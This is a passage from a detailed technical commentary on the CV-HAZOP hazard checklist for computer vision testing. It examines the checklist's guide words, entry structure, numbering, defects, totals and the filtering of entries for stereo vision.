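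"Early / Late" and "Before / After" are harder to tell apart. The definitions tie the first pair to a timetable and the second to the order of events. A flash that fires a tenth of a second late has missed its schedule, and if the exposure has already finished, it has also fired out of sequence. The entries for light sources, the medium and single objects use only "Before" and "After", for both meanings. For example, entry 39 describes a lamp that moves along its path earlier than expected, while entry 40 describes a lamp that has gone before the camera starts recording.

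### How 52 parameters give 884 combinations

Zendel and colleagues paired every parameter with every guide word:

52 × 17 = 884 combinations.

For the three locations with complete parameter lists, multiplying the number of parameters by the 17 guide words gives 8 × 17 = 136 combinations for light sources, 5 × 17 = 85 for the medium and 10 × 17 = 170 for the single object. The remaining 493 combinations belong to the other four locations.

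The total depends on the convention of counting each of five pairs, such as "Close / Remote", as one guide word. If each half counted separately, there would be 22 guide words and 1,144 combinations. This convention is not entirely consistent, since "More" and "Less" are also opposites but count as two. The, checklist rows list the halves separately, with one entry for an object that is too close and another for one that is too remote. The chart summarising the results also splits the pairs, but it leaves out "Early / Late" and so has 20 columns of guide words.

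The exact total matters mainly to someone estimating how long a similar study will take. An extra guide word adds 52 combinations, about three times as many as the 17 added by an extra parameter. This explains why the authors were keen to avoid redundant guide words, and it makes the inclusion of both "Early / Late" and "Before / After" look slightly excessive. The total of 884 counts the pairings the analysts had to consider, not hazards, since a pairing may lead to several entries or none.

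### Where the guide words mislead

The effect of "More" and "Less" depends on how the parameter is defined. The example given for "Less" is a medium that is thinner than expected. In the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, "Less" applied to the transparency of the medium gives one that is optically *thicker* than expected (entry 183). Both are correct, because the first refers to density and the second to transparency, which decreases as density increases. For the same reason, the entries for "More" particles refer the reader to "Less" transparency (entry 243), and a tester looking for thick fog will find it under both words.

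Distance causes a similar problem. For the position of a light source, "More" means that the lamp is further away, so the scene is darker (entry 19). For the position of a single object, the analysts used "Close" and "Remote" instead of "More" and "Less". A tester collecting every entry about nearness would have to look under "Less" for lamps and "Close" for objects.

Orientations cannot usefully be ranked as larger or smaller, since an object turned by 350 degrees is almost back where it started. The analysts read "More" as a more unusual orientation than expected and "Less" as a less usual one. These mean the same thing, and entry 347 refers back to "More".

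"No" is even less predictable. It means light of a single colour when applied to the spectrum of a lamp (entry 75), but no distinct colour when applied to the spectrum of the medium (entry 197). For the spectrum of an object, the checklist contains both readings (entries 421 and 425). "No" can also mean that a quantity is zero or unknown. The medium has one entry for air without particles and another for air that may or may not contain them (entries 237 and 239). This ambiguity probably did more good than harm during the search, because each reading led to a different situation, but it makes it harder for users to guess where a hazard is listed. Anyone building a similar catalogue could define "No", "More" and "Less" for each parameter in advance and still allow the analysts to add further readings.

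Some pairings of parameter and guide word hardly make sense. "Close" and "Remote" do not apply to a camera's electronics, and the guide words for time fit the medium and the optics poorly. The checklist marks "Remote" orientation of an object as not applicable (entry 361). It lists a spatially periodic position for a single lamp as "MISSING" (entries 34 and 35), understandably, because one lamp has only one position at a time. Evenly spaced street lamps appear under the number of light sources instead (entry 12).

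Analysts can sometimes make an awkward pairing useful by taking the guide word less literally. They applied "Close" to a spectrum, which does not extend through space, by reading it as two peaks of colour too near each other to separate (entry 95). Although time fits the medium poorly, they applied "Faster" to the medium's particles and got streaks that hide parts of the scene (entry 271), as driving snow does in a camera image.

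Persisting with the guide words can also lead to effects that no ordinary camera would record. Applying "Faster" to the position of a lamp produced the Doppler shift, the change in colour of a light source as it moves towards or away from the observer (entry 56). If the lamp is on a car travelling at 30 metres a second, green light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres shifts by about 0.00006 nanometres.

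Pairing every parameter with every guide word does not guarantee that the obvious cases reach the list. For the intensity of light sources, the checklist has entries for a lamp that is off (entry 123) and one that is too strong (entry 125), but none that applies "Less" to cover a lamp weaker than expected, even though entries 148 and 185 refer to such an entry. A tester is still unlikely to overlook dim scenes altogether, because underexposure appears in many other places.

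## Turning a combination into a hazard entry

To turn a combination such as "Faster" applied to "particles" into a hazard entry, an analyst has to decide what fast particles would be in a real scene, how they would affect the image, and how that image could mislead a program. The analysts spent a year on this work, including their meetings.

### Who did the analysis

Zendel and colleagues had several people analyse each location in parallel. For each combination, a contributor wrote at least one meaning, worked out the direct consequences for the system, and then considered which hazards could follow. The contributors then compared and discussed their findings and merged them into one list. According to Zendel, the discussion is meant to make the results more consistent and remove duplicates.

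At least three of the paper's four authors worked on each location, so the 884 locations required at least 3 × 884 = 2,652 interpretations. At five minutes each, that makes 221 hours of work before the authors compared their results.

In a chemical plant, a HAZOP team normally discusses each deviation together. When analysts work separately, the first suggestion doesn't steer everyone else's thinking. Given "No" and "texture", one analyst may think of a white wall and another of a clean window, whereas a group that starts with the wall may never think of the window. But three analysts working separately may also describe the same hazard differently, and somebody has to notice the duplicates.

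Comparing separate lists can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards everybody missed. Suppose one analyst finds 80 hazards, another finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. The second analyst found 48 of the first one's 80, or 60 per cent. If that analyst also found 60 per cent of all the hazards there are, the total is 60 / 0.6 = 100. Together the two found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92, so about eight are missing. This estimate is probably too low, because obvious hazards tend to appear on both lists, which inflates the overlap. Zendel and colleagues don't report how far their contributors' lists overlapped, but a team building a similar catalogue could easily keep the individual lists and make this estimate.

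The four authors all worked at AIT. In the 2015 paper's acknowledgements, they thank six other people for extensive contributions to the analysis. Three were from Siemens in Munich, one from HCI, an image-processing research centre in Heidelberg, one from Fraunhofer IPA, a German institute for manufacturing engineering and automation, and one from AIT. That makes ten contributors, half of them from outside AIT. In *ERCIM News*, however, Zendel and colleagues mention nine computer vision experts and don't explain the difference. The 2015 paper describes the contributors' expertise as covering testing and analysis as well as vision, so perhaps one of the ten did not count as a vision expert, but this is a guess.

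The paper also doesn't state which locations the six additional contributors worked on. This would be useful to know, because a HAZOP can only find what its participants can imagine. In his general description of the method, Zendel calls for experts and users who work with the real system, but CV-HAZOP had no particular system and so no obvious users to ask. A technician who cleans tram cameras, for example, might have contributed a lot about condensation and spiders' webs.

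### When a combination counts as meaningful

A combination is "meaningful" if any contributor found a meaningful interpretation of it, and "meaningless" if nobody did. If two analysts find no interpretation but a third does, the combination is kept. Calling a combination meaningful doesn't imply that the situation is likely or serious.

Taken literally, this rule conflicts with the instruction that every contributor assign at least one meaning to every combination, which would leave no combination meaningless. The instruction was probably a request to try hard before giving up. It does put some pressure on contributors to write something down, and a few entries look like the result.

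Still, a low threshold suits this kind of search. Each user has to read and strike out any far-fetched entry that gets into the list. If 300 of the 947 entries were useless for a task and each took 20 seconds to dismiss, the user would lose 100 minutes. Wrongly discarding a hazard is a worse mistake, because users cannot tell that it is missing.

### What each column contains

Entry 1154, on the resolution of the camera's sensor, shows how the columns fit together.

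| Column | What it contains | Entry 1154 |
|---|---|---|
| HID | The number by which users cite the entry | 1154 |
| Location / parameter | The part of the model and the property under examination | Observer / resolution |
| Guide word | The prompt | More |
| Meaning | What the deviation amounts to | The sensor has a higher resolution than expected |
| Consequence | What follows directly from it | The image contains more noise than expected |
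| Hazard (2015) or Example (2017) | How this makes the output worse | The program makes more errors in interpreting the scene |

If a sensor has four times as many pixels but stays the same size, each pixel receives only a quarter of the light. The random variation in the number of photons it collects is then twice as large relative to the signal, so a program that compares individual pixels may do worse with the higher-resolution camera. Without the consequence, this entry would look like a mistake, because more pixels sound like an improvement.

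In 2015 the authors strictly separated consequences from hazards. A consequence was neither harmful nor helpful in itself, while a hazard was a decrease in the system's performance or quality. Entry 724, for example, covers objects that are more transparent than expected. As a consequence, more objects are visible than usual, which could be useful for a security camera. This becomes a hazard when the extra clutter confuses the program.

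One meaning may also have several consequences, each of which can become its own entry. Strongly curved lenses bend straight lines near the edge of the picture, so a program may misjudge the geometry of the scene (entry 982). They also darken the picture towards its edges (entry 983). Entries can also share a first consequence and differ in what follows. Entries 539 and 542 both start from a scene that has more objects than expected and is therefore more complex. In entry 539 the program misses some of the objects, while in entry 542 one object partly covers another and the program mistakes the visible pieces for separate things. Because of this branching, the list has more entries than there were combinations.

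In the 2015 paper, the last column was called "Hazards", and the last step was to derive consequences and hazards from each meaning. In the 2017 version, which Zendel reprints, the column is called "Example". The analysts derive consequences and then give an example that clarifies the entry for a specific application, such as stereo vision, object tracking or face detection. The whole row now represents the hazard.

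The new heading makes it easier to apply an entry to other vision tasks. In entry 445, an object has no texture, and the last column records that "No reliable correspondences can be found". A correspondence is a match between two images, so a developer of a face detector that works on single photographs might conclude that the hazard is irrelevant. If the sentence is presented as an example from stereo vision, the developer can think of another example, such as an overexposed face on which no features are visible.

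But the heading changed more than the contents. Entry 125, on a light source that is too strong, has "Overexposure of lit objects" in both versions, and this wording isn't an example from any particular application. The supplement to the group's stereo study, also from 2017, again has a "hazard" column and adds an "entry" column for the stereo wording. A column's contents are therefore a safer guide than its heading when comparing the publications.

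### Particles, one guide word at a time

The six entries below, from the supplement that Zendel reprints, show what the analysts did with the loosely defined parameter "particles".

| Guide word | HID | Meaning | Consequence | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 237 | The medium contains no particles | Nothing in the medium scatters the light | Systems that need particles, for example to show how a fluid flows, work less well |
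| More | 244 | The particles are larger than expected | They appear as distinct objects | The program misinterprets them as objects |
| More | 245 | The particles are larger than the light's wavelength | Geometric scattering | A reference to "Less" transparency or "More" texture |
| Where else | 259 | Particles fill parts of the scene with different density | Different areas show different visual effects | The quality of recognition varies across the image |
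| Close | 266 | Particles are very close to the camera | A single particle may cover a larger part of the scene | The program confuses it with a real object |
| Faster | 271 | Particles move faster than expected | The particles show motion blur | Blurred particles hide parts of the scene |

The guide word "No" is awkward to apply to particles, because nearly every vision program works better in clean air. To find a hazard, the analyst had to think of a system that needs particles, such as one that measures how a fluid flows. For stereo vision, the authors instead found that a program can't detect the border between two media when both media and the border itself are clean. A robot with stereo cameras at the edge of a still, clear pool may measure the distance to the tiles on the bottom without detecting the water.

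In entries 244 and 245, "more particles" refers to size, although the phrase would normally mean a greater number. Entry 244 concerns particles big enough to be seen individually, such as hailstones, whereas a droplet of mist only adds to a general greyness. The threshold in entry 245 is much lower: the wavelength of visible light, roughly 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres. Fog droplets are commonly around 10 micrometres across, and drizzle, snow and pollen also exceed the threshold, so the entry covers almost everything that people would call particles. It excludes very fine smoke, which scatters blue light more strongly than red. A program that relies on colour might therefore cope with white fog and fail in blue smoke, or the other way round.

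The stereo version of entry 259 describes a view from under a roof, with snow falling only in the part of the scene outside. A single error rate for such a picture can mislead a tester because it hides the difference between the two parts. If the program gets 2 per cent of the pixels wrong in the sheltered half and 20 per cent wrong in the snowy half, the average is 11 per cent.

A numerical example helps illustrate entry 266. An object of width *W* at distance *Z* spans *f* · *W* / *Z* pixels, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. With *f* = 700, a snowflake 5 millimetres wide that passes 20 centimetres from the lens spans 17.5 pixels. A road sign half a metre wide at a distance of 20 metres also spans 17.5 pixels. The snowflake would usually be out of focus, which would make it look less like a sign but also larger.

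Speed has a similar effect. A raindrop 2 millimetres across at a distance of 2 metres covers 0.7 of a pixel and is hardly visible if it is motionless. If it falls at 6 metres a second during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, it leaves a faint streak 6 centimetres long that covers 21 pixels. The analysts entered this under "Faster", but a tester can produce the same streak with ordinary rain and a longer exposure.

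The vague parameter worked well here. The analysts read it as presence, size, density, distance or speed, depending on the guide word. If they had called it "number of particles", they would probably still have found thick fog but might not have thought of the single snowflake near the lens.

### An object, a lens, an exposure and a model

Entries 444 and 445 both apply the guide word "No" to the texture of an object, meaning that the object has no texture. In entry 445 the object looks uniform, like a freshly painted door. In entry 444 the object is of a single colour, highly reflective or transparent, and programs that depend on texture don't work. A mirror is an odd example of a textureless object, because a picture of it shows the texture of whatever it reflects. A tester who wants to cover the guide word properly should therefore photograph both a mirror and a plain door.

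For the optics, the analysts applied "Spatial periodic" and wrote that the optical density of the lenses changes at regular intervals, "e.g., microlens array" (entry 997). A microlens array is a sheet of many tiny lenses. Each one projects its own small picture, so the scene appears many times at a reduced size, which strongly confuses the program. Few testers will meet this in an ordinary camera, but light-field cameras contain such an array by design, so a program that received the raw image from one would face this situation.

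The table in the 2017 paper lists entry 997 under "transmittance of optics", meaning how much light passes through. But a regular change in transmittance would only produce light and dark stripes, and the scene repeats because of the shape of the little lenses. The nearest entries in the supplement, 989 and 998, are listed under lens geometry, and 997 probably belongs there too.

Entry 1123 applies "Less" to the exposure in the camera's electronics. The exposure time is shorter than expected, the sensor captures less light, and details are "uncorrelated due to underexposure". A pixel that collects *N* particles of light on average has a random variation, or noise, of about √*N*. For 1,600 particles the noise is 40, or 2.5 per cent. If the exposure is sixteen times shorter, the pixel collects 100 particles and the noise is 10, or 10 per cent. A brick pattern whose light and dark parts differ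 by 5 per cent stands out from the noise in the longer exposure but is lost in the shorter one. The noise is also different in each camera of a stereo pair, so the program tries to match two unrelated random patterns.

Entry 1350 applies the guide word "Part of" to the algorithm's models. According to its columns, the models are incomplete, the system uses incomplete model data, and misdetections occur because the models are incomplete. The columns largely repeat one another, and the user has to work out which model the entry refers to. In a factory robot, it might be a computer drawing of a part that lacks the handle added last year, so the robot fails to recognise parts with handles. Because the omission is in the software, a tester can't find this hazard by looking at pictures alone, but has to know what the model contains and then choose a picture that shows what it lacks.

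### Defects in finished entries

The tables of examples in the 2015 and 2017 papers are labelled "simplified", and their entries are fairly clear. The rows in the supplement are rougher. In the short table, entry 1059 describes reflections between lenses that project the outline of the aperture into the image, creating a ghost that looks like an object. In the supplement, the consequence in the same entry is "Chromatic aberration in shape of aperture (See More Colour)". Chromatic aberration means coloured fringes, which come from a lens bending light of different colours by different amounts, not from reflections. The supplement's rows for the optics also have no parameter called "Colour", only one called "Spectrum".

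Judging the catalogue's quality therefore requires reading a stretch of the long list. In the abstract of the stereo study, Zendel and colleagues call the version they used improved, so these defects either remained after a revision or arose during it.

Entry 63 applies "Faster" to the position of a light source. The lamp moves faster than expected, stays at each place for a shorter time, and gives too little light. This is reasonable, because a searchlight that sweeps across a wall in half the expected time gives each brick half the light. The stereo wording is more forced. It asks for a long, thin light source, such as a neon tube, that creates an unusually long overexposed area. A moving lamp would leave a streak of that shape in a picture, but the neon tube doesn't move, and it produces too much light when the original hazard was too little.

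A reworded entry that no longer fits its guide word can make the tester's records false. Someone who photographs a neon tube can tick entry 63, and the dataset then appears to cover fast-moving lights although it contains none. Whoever rewords an entry should check that the new text still fits. If it doesn't, it would be more honest to delete the entry for that task and record the neon tube under the shape of the lamp.

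Entry 12 covers several light sources in a regular arrangement. Its consequence and hazard columns say only that these depend on the "combined param." This is true, since a row of street lamps might cause trouble through its brightness, colour or spacing, but it leaves the user to do the analysts' work. Two testers looking at the same photograph of a lit avenue can reach different decisions because neither knows what sort of failure to look for. The stereo version is much better because it specifies a row of lamps along a single epipolar line, where the program may match a lamp in one image with the wrong lamp in the other.

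The last column of entry 245 contains only a reference, "See Less Trans or More Texture", instead of a hazard. Such references save the analysts some writing and warn the reader about an overlap. But they give guide words and parameters instead of entry numbers, so the user has to search for the right rows. They also fail easily when somebody shortens the list. The stereo list still contains "Less" transparency of the medium (entry 183), but no entry that applies "More" to the medium's texture. Entry 655, which covers a scene with fewer shadows than expected, has the same problem. Its hazard is "Overexposure: similar to No", but the stereo list has no row for "No" under shadowing.

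In a few rows the consequence repeats the meaning, so the entry doesn't explain how the meaning leads to the hazard. In entry 1166, for example, the meaning is that part of each pixel's area is insensitive to light, the consequence is word for word the same, and the hazard is increased noise. A specialist can work out that if half of the area is insensitive, the pixel collects half the light and the noise grows by about 41 per cent relative to the signal. A newcomer has to take the connection on trust and will find it hard to judge how large the insensitive area must be before it matters. Entries 523, 1162 and 1168 have the same defect.

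Entries 478 and 479 both concern an object that reflects more light than expected. In entry 478 the surface is shiny like a mirror, and the program doesn't recognise the object. In entry 479 the camera is overexposed, and the program takes reflected objects for real ones. The last cells of these entries would make more sense swapped, since a mirror shows false objects and overexposure hides real ones. The mix-up has led to two readings of entry 479 in the authors' own work. The 2017 journal paper counts it among the hazards that produce overexposure, whereas the stereo supplement rewords it as an object that mirrors other parts of the scene. Results for this entry therefore concern different situations in the two publications.

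Entries 45, 46 and 47 are near-duplicates. All three apply "In front of" to the position of a light source, and all mean that the lamp is part of the scene. They differ in the lamp's effect on the picture: it overexposes the area around it (45), causes reflections in the optics (46) or seems to send out rays (47). A single photograph taken towards the low sun may well show all three effects. If these are three of the ten entries on a tester's list, that photograph covers 30 per cent of the list, and a dataset without such a picture loses 30 per cent for a single omission.

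Merging the three entries would also make it harder to tell which effect is present, and the remedies may differ. A developer might shorten the exposure to deal with overexposure, but change the lens or its coating to deal with reflections. A street lamp in fog may have a large bright halo without any rays. For a fair count, testers could keep the entries separate and report how many different photographs they needed to cover them.

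The case for merging is stronger for entries 141 and 142, which both describe a lamp with a narrower beam than expected. Both give the same meaning, that the beam is focused, and the same consequence, that only fractions of the objects receive light. The hazard in entry 141 is that large parts of the scene may be dark, and in entry 142 that the light falls unevenly on surfaces. A picture of a road lit by a single headlamp fits either description. In the stereo wording, entry 141 requires a mostly dark scene, while entry 142 requires one prominent object, half lit and half in darkness. The generic list lacks this guidance, so two careful testers could assign the same picture to different entries.

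## How the entries are numbered, counted and grouped

In their 2015 paper, Zendel and colleagues printed sample entries without numbers, so readers had only the location, parameter and guide word to identify a row, and several entries can share the same combination. For example, "Less" applied to the position of a light source gives both entry 21, in which a lamp close to the camera overexposes one part of the scene and leaves another too dark, and entry 22, in which only things close to the lamp receive enough light.

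The 2017 journal paper, which Zendel reprints, gives every row a hazard identifier (HID), so two teams testing different programs can both report a result for entry 22 and know they mean the same situation.

### What the number reveals about an entry

The two papers don't explain how the authors assigned the identifiers, but the printed entries are ordered by location, starting with the light sources and then following the model's order. Within each location, the entries are grouped by parameter, and within each parameter they follow the order of the guide words. For the texture of an object, "No" gives entries 444 and 445, "Less" gives 449, "As well as" 451, "Spatial periodic" 457 and 458, "Spatial aperiodic" 459, and "Remote" 468. The next parameter, reflectance, starts again with "No" at 475.

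The guide words in the catalogue don't quite follow the order of the published table, which puts all the words for space before those for time. For the position of a lamp, for example, regular and irregular movement over time (entries 37 and 38) come before "In front of" (45 to 47) and "Behind" (50 and 52), while "Faster" comes near the end (63). Readers looking for a particular guide word in a long parameter will find it sooner if they follow the catalogue's order.

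The printed entries also make it possible to reconstruct roughly which identifiers belong to each location.

| Location | Approximate range | Entries that help to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Light Sources | 0 to 170 | 0, no lamp at all; 147, a beam that points the opposite way |
| Medium | 170 to 275 | 183, fog; 271, fast particles |
| Object | 275 to 535 | 275, an object without a definable position, such as a cloud; 523, two transparent objects seen through each other |
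| Objects | 535 to 770 | 536, a scene without objects; 758, coloured rings on an oil slick |
| Observer – Optomechanics | 770 to 1110 | 790, cameras close together; 1105, outlines duplicated by reflections between lenses |
| Observer – Electronics | 1110 to at least 1168 | 1120, an exposure that is too long; 1168, the sensor's resolution |
| Algorithm | Includes 1350 | 1350, incomplete models |

Some of these limits are known more precisely than others. The medium's range must end between 271 and 275, but the light sources' range could end anywhere from 147 to 182. The start of the algorithm's range is the least certain and could lie anywhere between 1169 and 1350.

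The order can help a reader guess what an entry is about from its number. The journal paper lists entry 1043 as a cause of overexposure and entry 1054 as a cause of underexposure, but describes neither. Entry 1059 applies "Where else" to the aperture, the opening that lets light into the camera. "More" and "Less" come before "Where else" in the order, so 1043 is probably an aperture that is too wide and 1054 one that is too narrow. This is an inference, and it is worth checking against the two rows if they are available.

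### Why the totals differ

The conference paper and the journal paper both list 947 entries, which their abstracts round down to "more than 900". Murschitz's slides from December 2018, *Testing Robustness of Computer Vision Systems*, give a total of about 1500. The abstract of Zendel's 2023 dissertation gives "over 1000 entries", but the main text gives 1470 and refers to the full list online. The figure of about 750 entries in the 2017 stereo study excludes most of the hazards that involve time.

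A total of 1470 entries fits both the figure of over 1000 and that of 1500, which is 1470 rounded to the nearest hundred. That leaves two totals to reconcile, 947 and 1470.

Growth of the list may be part of the explanation, since Zendel and colleagues said in 2015 that they didn't regard it as final and would add lessons from later evaluations, tests and systems in operation. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the journal paper that counts 947 entries already includes one numbered 1350. The identifiers start at 0, so there are 1,351 of them up to and including 1350. At least 1,351 − 947 = 404 of these must have belonged to uncounted rows or to no row.

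None of these publications explains the gap. The identifiers most likely come from the row numbers of a working table, which included rows for combinations that yielded no hazard. The annotated copy of the checklist supports this, because its rows marked "MISSING" (34 and 35) and its row marked not applicable (361) all have identifiers, although they describe no hazard. The papers also call the 947 entries "unique and meaningful", so the count may also exclude rows that only refer the reader to another row, such as 347.

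A rough calculation also suggests that a table of this kind would have more rows than hazards. If each of the 52 parameters had one row for each of the 20 columns of guide words in the authors' chart, the table would have 52 × 20 = 1,040 rows before anyone entered a second meaning for any combination. Later additions may also account for part of the difference, but the publications don't give their number.

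If this explanation is right, 1470 is the length of the table, and 947 is the better estimate of how many hazards the original analysis found. Even 947 is somewhat high, because it includes near-duplicates.

The choice of total matters most when someone calculates a percentage. A team that finds pictures for 200 entries has covered 21 per cent of a list of 947 entries, but only 14 per cent of a list of 1470. Two datasets that cover exactly the same hazards could therefore appear to differ by half. The safest course is to state which list the percentage refers to and publish the identifiers of the covered entries so that others can recalculate it.

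The identifiers have been more stable than the totals. Entries 271, 481, 1059 and 1123, for example, refer to the same combinations in the journal paper and in the supplement to the stereo study. The identifiers could easily change, though, because the journal paper advises users to add a new row when an entry is too general for their task. Inserting the row in its proper place and renumbering the rest would change every later identifier. Adding it at the end would preserve the existing identifiers, but the numbering would no longer follow the order of the model. Adding it at the end is still clearly better, because readers can re-sort a table but can't easily correct years of references to the wrong rows.

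### How productive the guide words were

Zendel and colleagues summarise the search in a heat map with seven rows, one for each location, and 20 columns, one for each guide word. Each cell gives the share of the location's parameters for which at least one contributor found a meaning for that guide word. For example, if contributors found a meaning for a guide word with four of the medium's five parameters, the cell would show 80 per cent.

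The authors wanted as many meaningful combinations as possible, and they describe the number found for most of the basic guide words as reasonably high. This is unsurprising, since nearly anything measurable can be more or less than expected. "More" and "Less", for example, apply to a lamp's brightness, a lens's curvature and a program's precision.

The authors attribute the lower values to the awkward pairings described earlier, such as "Close" with the camera's electronics and the time guide words with the medium and the optics.

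A guide word can be useful in a location even where its value is low. The analysts applied "Before" to the transparency of the optics and thought of a shutter that opens or closes too soon (entry 933). This led them to the rolling shutter, a common design in which the sensor records the rows of an image one after another. Suppose a sensor takes 20 milliseconds to record its rows while a van drives past at 10 metres a second. The van moves 20 centimetres between the first row and the last. At a distance of 10 metres and with a focal length of 700 pixels, that is a shift of 14 pixels, so the van's upright edges lean in the picture. An analyst who skipped the guide words for time because glass doesn't change might not have thought of this.

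A high value is hard to interpret, partly because a combination counted as meaningful if one contributor found an interpretation for it. A location could therefore have a higher value simply because more people worked on it. Suppose that each contributor has an even chance of finding an interpretation for a combination, independently of the others. With one contributor, half of the combinations would count as meaningful. The share would rise to 87.5 per cent (1 − 0.5³) with three contributors and 97 per cent with five.

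The heat map also does not reflect how many entries a combination produced or how much they matter. "Faster" applied to a lamp's position counts as meaningful whether the analysts thought only of the tiny Doppler shift or also of a searchlight that sweeps past too quickly. "In front of" applied to the same parameter counts once, although it produced three entries about glare and its side effects.

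The heat map is useful for judging the guide words, and someone building a similar catalogue could use it to decide which ones to drop for a location. However, a full row does not mean that the analysts found every hazard in that location. If they overlooked a parameter altogether, as they arguably did with refraction in the medium, the omission would not lower any of the values. Testing the list for completeness would require collecting failures from real systems and checking how many of them it already contains.

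### Eight causes of one white patch

When a catalogue groups hazards by cause, the same effect can appear in several entries, as overexposure does. Part of an image is overexposed when so much light reaches the sensor that the pixels there all have the highest possible value and no detail is left. The journal paper lists eight entries for hazards that cause it.

| HID | Location | What causes the overexposure |
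|---|---|---|
| 26 | Light Sources | A lamp is partly in view, cut off by the edge of the image |
| 125 | Light Sources | A lamp is stronger than expected |
| 479 | Object | An object reflects more light than expected |
| 482 | Object | An object has both shiny and dull surfaces, and the shiny part produces glare |
| 655 | Objects | The scene has fewer shadows than expected |
| 707 | Objects | A reflecting object is closer to the camera than expected |
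| 1043 | Observer – Optomechanics (inferred) | Probably an aperture that is too wide |
| 1120 | Observer – Electronics | The exposure is longer than expected |

The eight entries come from five of the seven locations, and more than a thousand identifiers lie between the first and the last.

Having eight separate entries for overexposure helps a tester who is planning new pictures. If the catalogue had a single entry called "overexposed image", the tester could fill it with eight photographs of the setting sun. With eight entries, the tester must also find a wet road, a chrome bumper and a snowfield without shadows, and deliberately set a camera wrongly. A program that handles the sun, which is small and usually near the top of the picture, may well fail on a snowfield that whitens the lower half.

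It also helps an engineer find the cause of a fault, once there is a way to tell the possible causes apart. A stereo system provides one, because its two cameras see nearly the same scene. In the stereo wording of entry 1120, one image is largely overexposed while the other still shows plenty of detail. The lamp or the weather could hardly make two matching cameras differ that much, so the engineer should check the camera's settings first. Glare, however, can shift with the viewpoint, so the stereo list has separate entries for a glare spot that hides different parts of an object in the two images (481) and one that hides the same parts in both (482).

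The drawback is that existing photographs can be hard to match to entries, because a photograph may not show what caused the effect. A saturated pixel in an 8-bit image has the value 255 whatever the cause. If a photograph shows a white patch on a car door, the sun may have been unusually strong, the paint unusually shiny or the car unusually close. In the stereo version of entry 707, the lamp that causes the glare is outside the picture. When the cause is unclear, the annotator has to guess it or mark several entries, and either choice makes the final count less reliable.

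Searching is slow as well. Someone who wants every entry that can produce a white patch has to read most of the catalogue, because the table lists only the eight that the authors found in three stereo datasets. Entries 45 (a lamp in full view) and 922 (light leaking into the camera through the side of the lens body) also lead to overexposure.

Other effects are less scattered. For images with little texture, the paper lists entries 444, 445 and 449, which all concern the texture of an object. For objects that hide one another, it lists 608 and 626, which both belong to occlusion under "Objects". In these cases the effect in the image is almost the same as its cause, so searching for either leads to the same part of the list. Exposure is different because every part of the chain from the lamp to the sensor affects how much light is recorded.

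If the whole catalogue were grouped by appearance instead, entry 21, the lamp close to the camera, would need two places because it produces overexposure and underexposure in the same picture. The catalogue lists it only under underexposure. A tester who had to photograph "underexposure" would also have no hint about how to produce it.

A second index would avoid the choice between grouping by cause and grouping by effect. Each entry would keep its identifier and its place under its cause, but an extra column would list all the effects visible in the image. At 20 seconds an entry, labelling 947 entries would take a little over five hours, whereas the analysis took a year. The AIT group later did something similar for road scenes, grouping the main hazards by their influence on the image, as Murschitz explains.

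### The online list and the extension to LiDAR

The full list was on the project's website in December 2018, when Murschitz linked to it, and in April 2023 Zendel still described it as freely available online. Its availability in 2026 is unconfirmed. An HID can't be interpreted without the row it refers to, so a team that labels images with HIDs should store a dated copy of the list with them. If the website is unavailable, the dissertation's supplement is a partial substitute. It reprints the entries chosen for stereo vision with their original meanings, consequences and hazards.

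In the same dissertation, Zendel mentions an ongoing project to apply the analysis to LiDAR (light detection and ranging), which measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. Zendel gives no results, and the project's outcome since 2023 is also unconfirmed.

Much of the existing list should also apply to LiDAR. Fog weakens a laser pulse both on its way out and on its way back, and a black coat reflects very little of it. Other entries, such as the one about automatic white balance (429), would have to be removed. The model would also need to change, because a LiDAR sensor contains both the light source and the observer, whereas the original model places every light source outside the system under test.

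Zendel's reason for the extension is that designers increasingly combine types of sensor so that one can make up for another's weaknesses. This works only if the sensors fail in different situations. Reflections, transparent objects and very dark materials can cause both cameras and LiDAR to fail, as the gaps in the laser-scanned ground truth showed. If the same identifiers covered both sensors, a designer could look up which entries cause both to fail, and therefore where adding LiDAR to a camera is unlikely to help.

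## Filtering the catalogue for a particular task

The generic catalogue has entries for projectors, pairs of cameras and underwater scenes, and no single vision system needs them all. To make a specialised list, a tester has to pick out the entries that matter for one task, then reword them so that anyone looking at a picture can decide whether it fits the entry. Zendel calls this "concretization" and recommends that experts and users of the application do it together.

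### The procedure in order

In 2015 Zendel and colleagues published the checklist with a guideline for using it, and the journal version sets out the guideline in steps. The tester first writes down the system's intent and domain. The intent is what the system should produce, such as a map of distances. The domain is the conditions and surroundings in which it has to work.

The tester then checks whether each entry's meaning and consequence can both occur in this domain, and whether the example in the last column suits the task. If an entry applies but is too general, the tester adds a more specific version. Finally, the tester checks whether the hazard would be visible in a test image, because otherwise nobody can use the entry to choose or label images.

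In an invented example, a single monochrome camera hangs above a conveyor belt in a parcel depot, and a program has to find and read the barcode on each parcel. The hall is closed, the lighting is constant, and the belt runs at 2 metres a second.

| HID | Generic situation | Decision for the parcel reader |
|---|---|---|
| 183 | The medium lets less light through than expected | Drop, because the air in the hall is clear |
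| 305 | An object moves faster than expected and leaves a smear | Keep, because an exposure of 1/500 of a second smears the barcode by 4 millimetres |
| 429 | The scene contains more of one colour than expected, and the white balance shifts all the colours | Drop, because a monochrome camera has no white balance |
| 482 | An object has shiny and dull parts and shows glare | Keep and reword: clear tape over the label reflects a lamp and hides part of the barcode |
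| 790 | The cameras are close together | Drop, because there is only one camera |
| 1350 | The algorithm's models are incomplete | Move to a separate list, because a picture doesn't show which barcode formats the program knows |

Entry 429 shows why the tester has to check an entry's consequence as well as its meaning. A red parcel may well fill the view, but that has no consequence with this camera. Entry 183 would have to be restored if the hall turned out to be full of cardboard dust, so recording the reason for each deletion is useful. Entry 1350 could still cause a failure, so someone should check for it another way, such as by reading the program's documentation.

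The guideline also suggests using the list from a comparable task as a template. This saves a lot of reading, but the template lacks any entries its makers deleted for their own reasons. For example, a depot with colour cameras that started from the list above would miss entry 429.

### Six experts and 947 entries

For the journal study, which Zendel reprints, six computer vision experts filtered the catalogue for stereo vision. Only some of them had worked with the list before. The task's intent was to calculate a disparity for every pixel from two cameras in a fixed arrangement. Its domain was indoor rooms and outdoor road scenes, including snow, fog and rain.

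The group simplified the task with three assumptions:

- The program uses only greyscale information.
- Both cameras start and stop each exposure at exactly the same instant.
- The program works from the current pair of images and keeps no history.

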